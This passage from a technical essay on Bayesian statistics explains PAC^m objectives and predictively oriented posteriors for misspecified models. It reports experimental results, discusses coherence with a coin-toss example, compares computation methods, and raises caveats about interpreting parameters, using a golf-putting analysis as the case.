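where θ₁, …, θₘ are independent draws from ρ. With m = 1 this is the standard objective. As m grows, the first term falls towards the log loss of the averaged forecast on the sample. For the two models with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.20 for m = 1, 0.95 for m = 2 and 0.73 for m = 10, against a limit of 0.69.

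Their main theorem bounds the averaged forecast's log loss, with high probability, by this objective plus a term that doesn't depend on ρ. As in Masegosa's bound, that term depends on the unknown data distribution. It can also grow with m, so a larger m doesn't always give a better guarantee. In experiments on predicting the bottom half of an image from the top half, the benefit levelled off or reversed when m approached the number of examples in each training step.

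Morningstar and colleagues first tested the method on five points from a mixture of two widely separated Gaussians, using the N(θ, 1) model. The Bayesian forecast had a KL divergence of 9.6 bits from the truth. Their method reduced this to 0.38 bits in the limit of large m. They then trained small neural networks on 10,000 points from three regression problems, each violating the model in a different way. The table gives the KL divergence between the true distribution and the forecast.

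| Problem | Standard objective | Masegosa's tighter version | PAC^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| More noise than the model assumes | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise that varies with the input | 20.3 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| Outcomes from a mixture | 14.2 | 11.6 | 0.15 |

Masegosa's correction helped least with the mixture, as the Gaussian example suggests it would. Morningstar and colleagues deliberately chose problems for which the model was badly misspecified. All three methods did well when the model's likelihood matched the data, so a Bayesian who recognised the misspecification could have fixed it by changing the model.

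### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, score the averaged forecast directly. Their posterior is the ρ that minimises

η Σᵢ S(p̄, xᵢ) + KL(ρ‖π)

S is a *proper scoring rule*, a loss for forecasts that is lowest in expectation when the forecast is the true distribution. With log loss, the objective differs from the one the Gibbs posterior minimizes only in that the averaging happens inside the logarithm. West counts such posteriors as Bayesian decisions.

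Their main theorem compares the new forecast with that of a Gibbs posterior that uses the same scoring rule, for i.i.d. data and a total weight ηn of about √n. If some average of hypotheses beats the best single one, the new forecast is strictly better than the Gibbs forecast in large enough samples and approaches the best average. If some average equals the true distribution, as in the Gaussian example, the new forecast approaches that distribution. With log loss, regions that contain 95% of the forecast probability then contain 95% of new observations in the limit.

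If the model is correct, the new forecast can be worse than the Gibbs forecast, but only by an amount that shrinks roughly as (log n)/√n. The introduction's claim that these posteriors do better "in finite samples" is therefore too broad. The theorem also requires regularity conditions, which are harder to satisfy for log loss than for bounded scores.

In their largest experiment, McLatchie and colleagues predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. The redshifts have a long tail of high values that the regression model couldn't reproduce. The Bayesian prediction intervals were too narrow at high confidence levels, but the new posterior's coverage was much closer to the stated level.

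### What the new posteriors give up

These posteriors are not coherent in Bissiri and colleagues' sense, because they depend on whether the data are processed together or one observation at a time. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal prior weights, and it lands heads once and tails once. If we minimise the new objective on both tosses together, with log loss and η = 1, the weight on 0.9 is 50%. If we process the head first, the weight rises to 76%, and using that result as the prior for the tail brings it down to 43%. Processing the tail first gives 57%. Bayes' rule gives 50% in every case. With the new objective, a learner who wants to add an observation has to keep the old data and redo the minimisation on all of it.

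The posterior is also harder to compute. The weight of each hypothesis depends on the averaged forecast, which depends on all the other weights, so there is no formula like prior times likelihood. The 2025 paper simulates many interacting copies of the parameters, a method that needs careful tuning and is impractical in high dimensions without further work.

McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, make the computation much easier. They sample m parameter values jointly from a distribution with an explicit formula, which for log loss is proportional to

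π(θ₁) × … × π(θₘ) × ∏ᵢ [(1/m) Σⱼ p(xᵢ|θⱼ)]^(mη)

Standard sampling software can handle this distribution. Under certain conditions, the forecast error added by the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/m. If mη is a whole number, a faster method can be used. With m = 256 and crime data from 85 French regions, it drew 4,000 samples in about two minutes, compared with about four hours for a general-purpose sampler.

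The formula also shows that the new approach is close to ordinary Bayesian inference. With 10,000 observations, η = 1/100 and m = 100, the exponent mη is 1. The distribution is then exactly the Bayesian posterior for a larger model in which each observation comes from an equal mixture of 100 hypotheses. A Bayesian who adopted that model from the start would make the same forecasts and could update coherently, provided m stayed fixed as more data arrived.

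The parameters also change meaning. In the Gaussian example, a weight of one half on θ = 2 means that θ = 2 best describes half the data, not that we believe with 50% probability that the true mean is 2. More data won't move this weight to 0 or 1. McLatchie and colleagues consider this an advantage because the spread of the posterior shows where the model fails. They also argue that the parameters are easier to interpret than those of a mixture model.

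McLatchie and colleagues' analysis of 5,988 golf putts shows how difficult this interpretation can be. They modeled the chance of success as a logistic function of distance, and the new posterior had two peaks for the effect of distance. They suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. But the model treats each putt as a separate success or failure, so only the average success rate at each distance matters. Two groups would produce the same data as one group whose success rate followed the average of the two curves, so the two peaks are not evidence for one explanation over the other.
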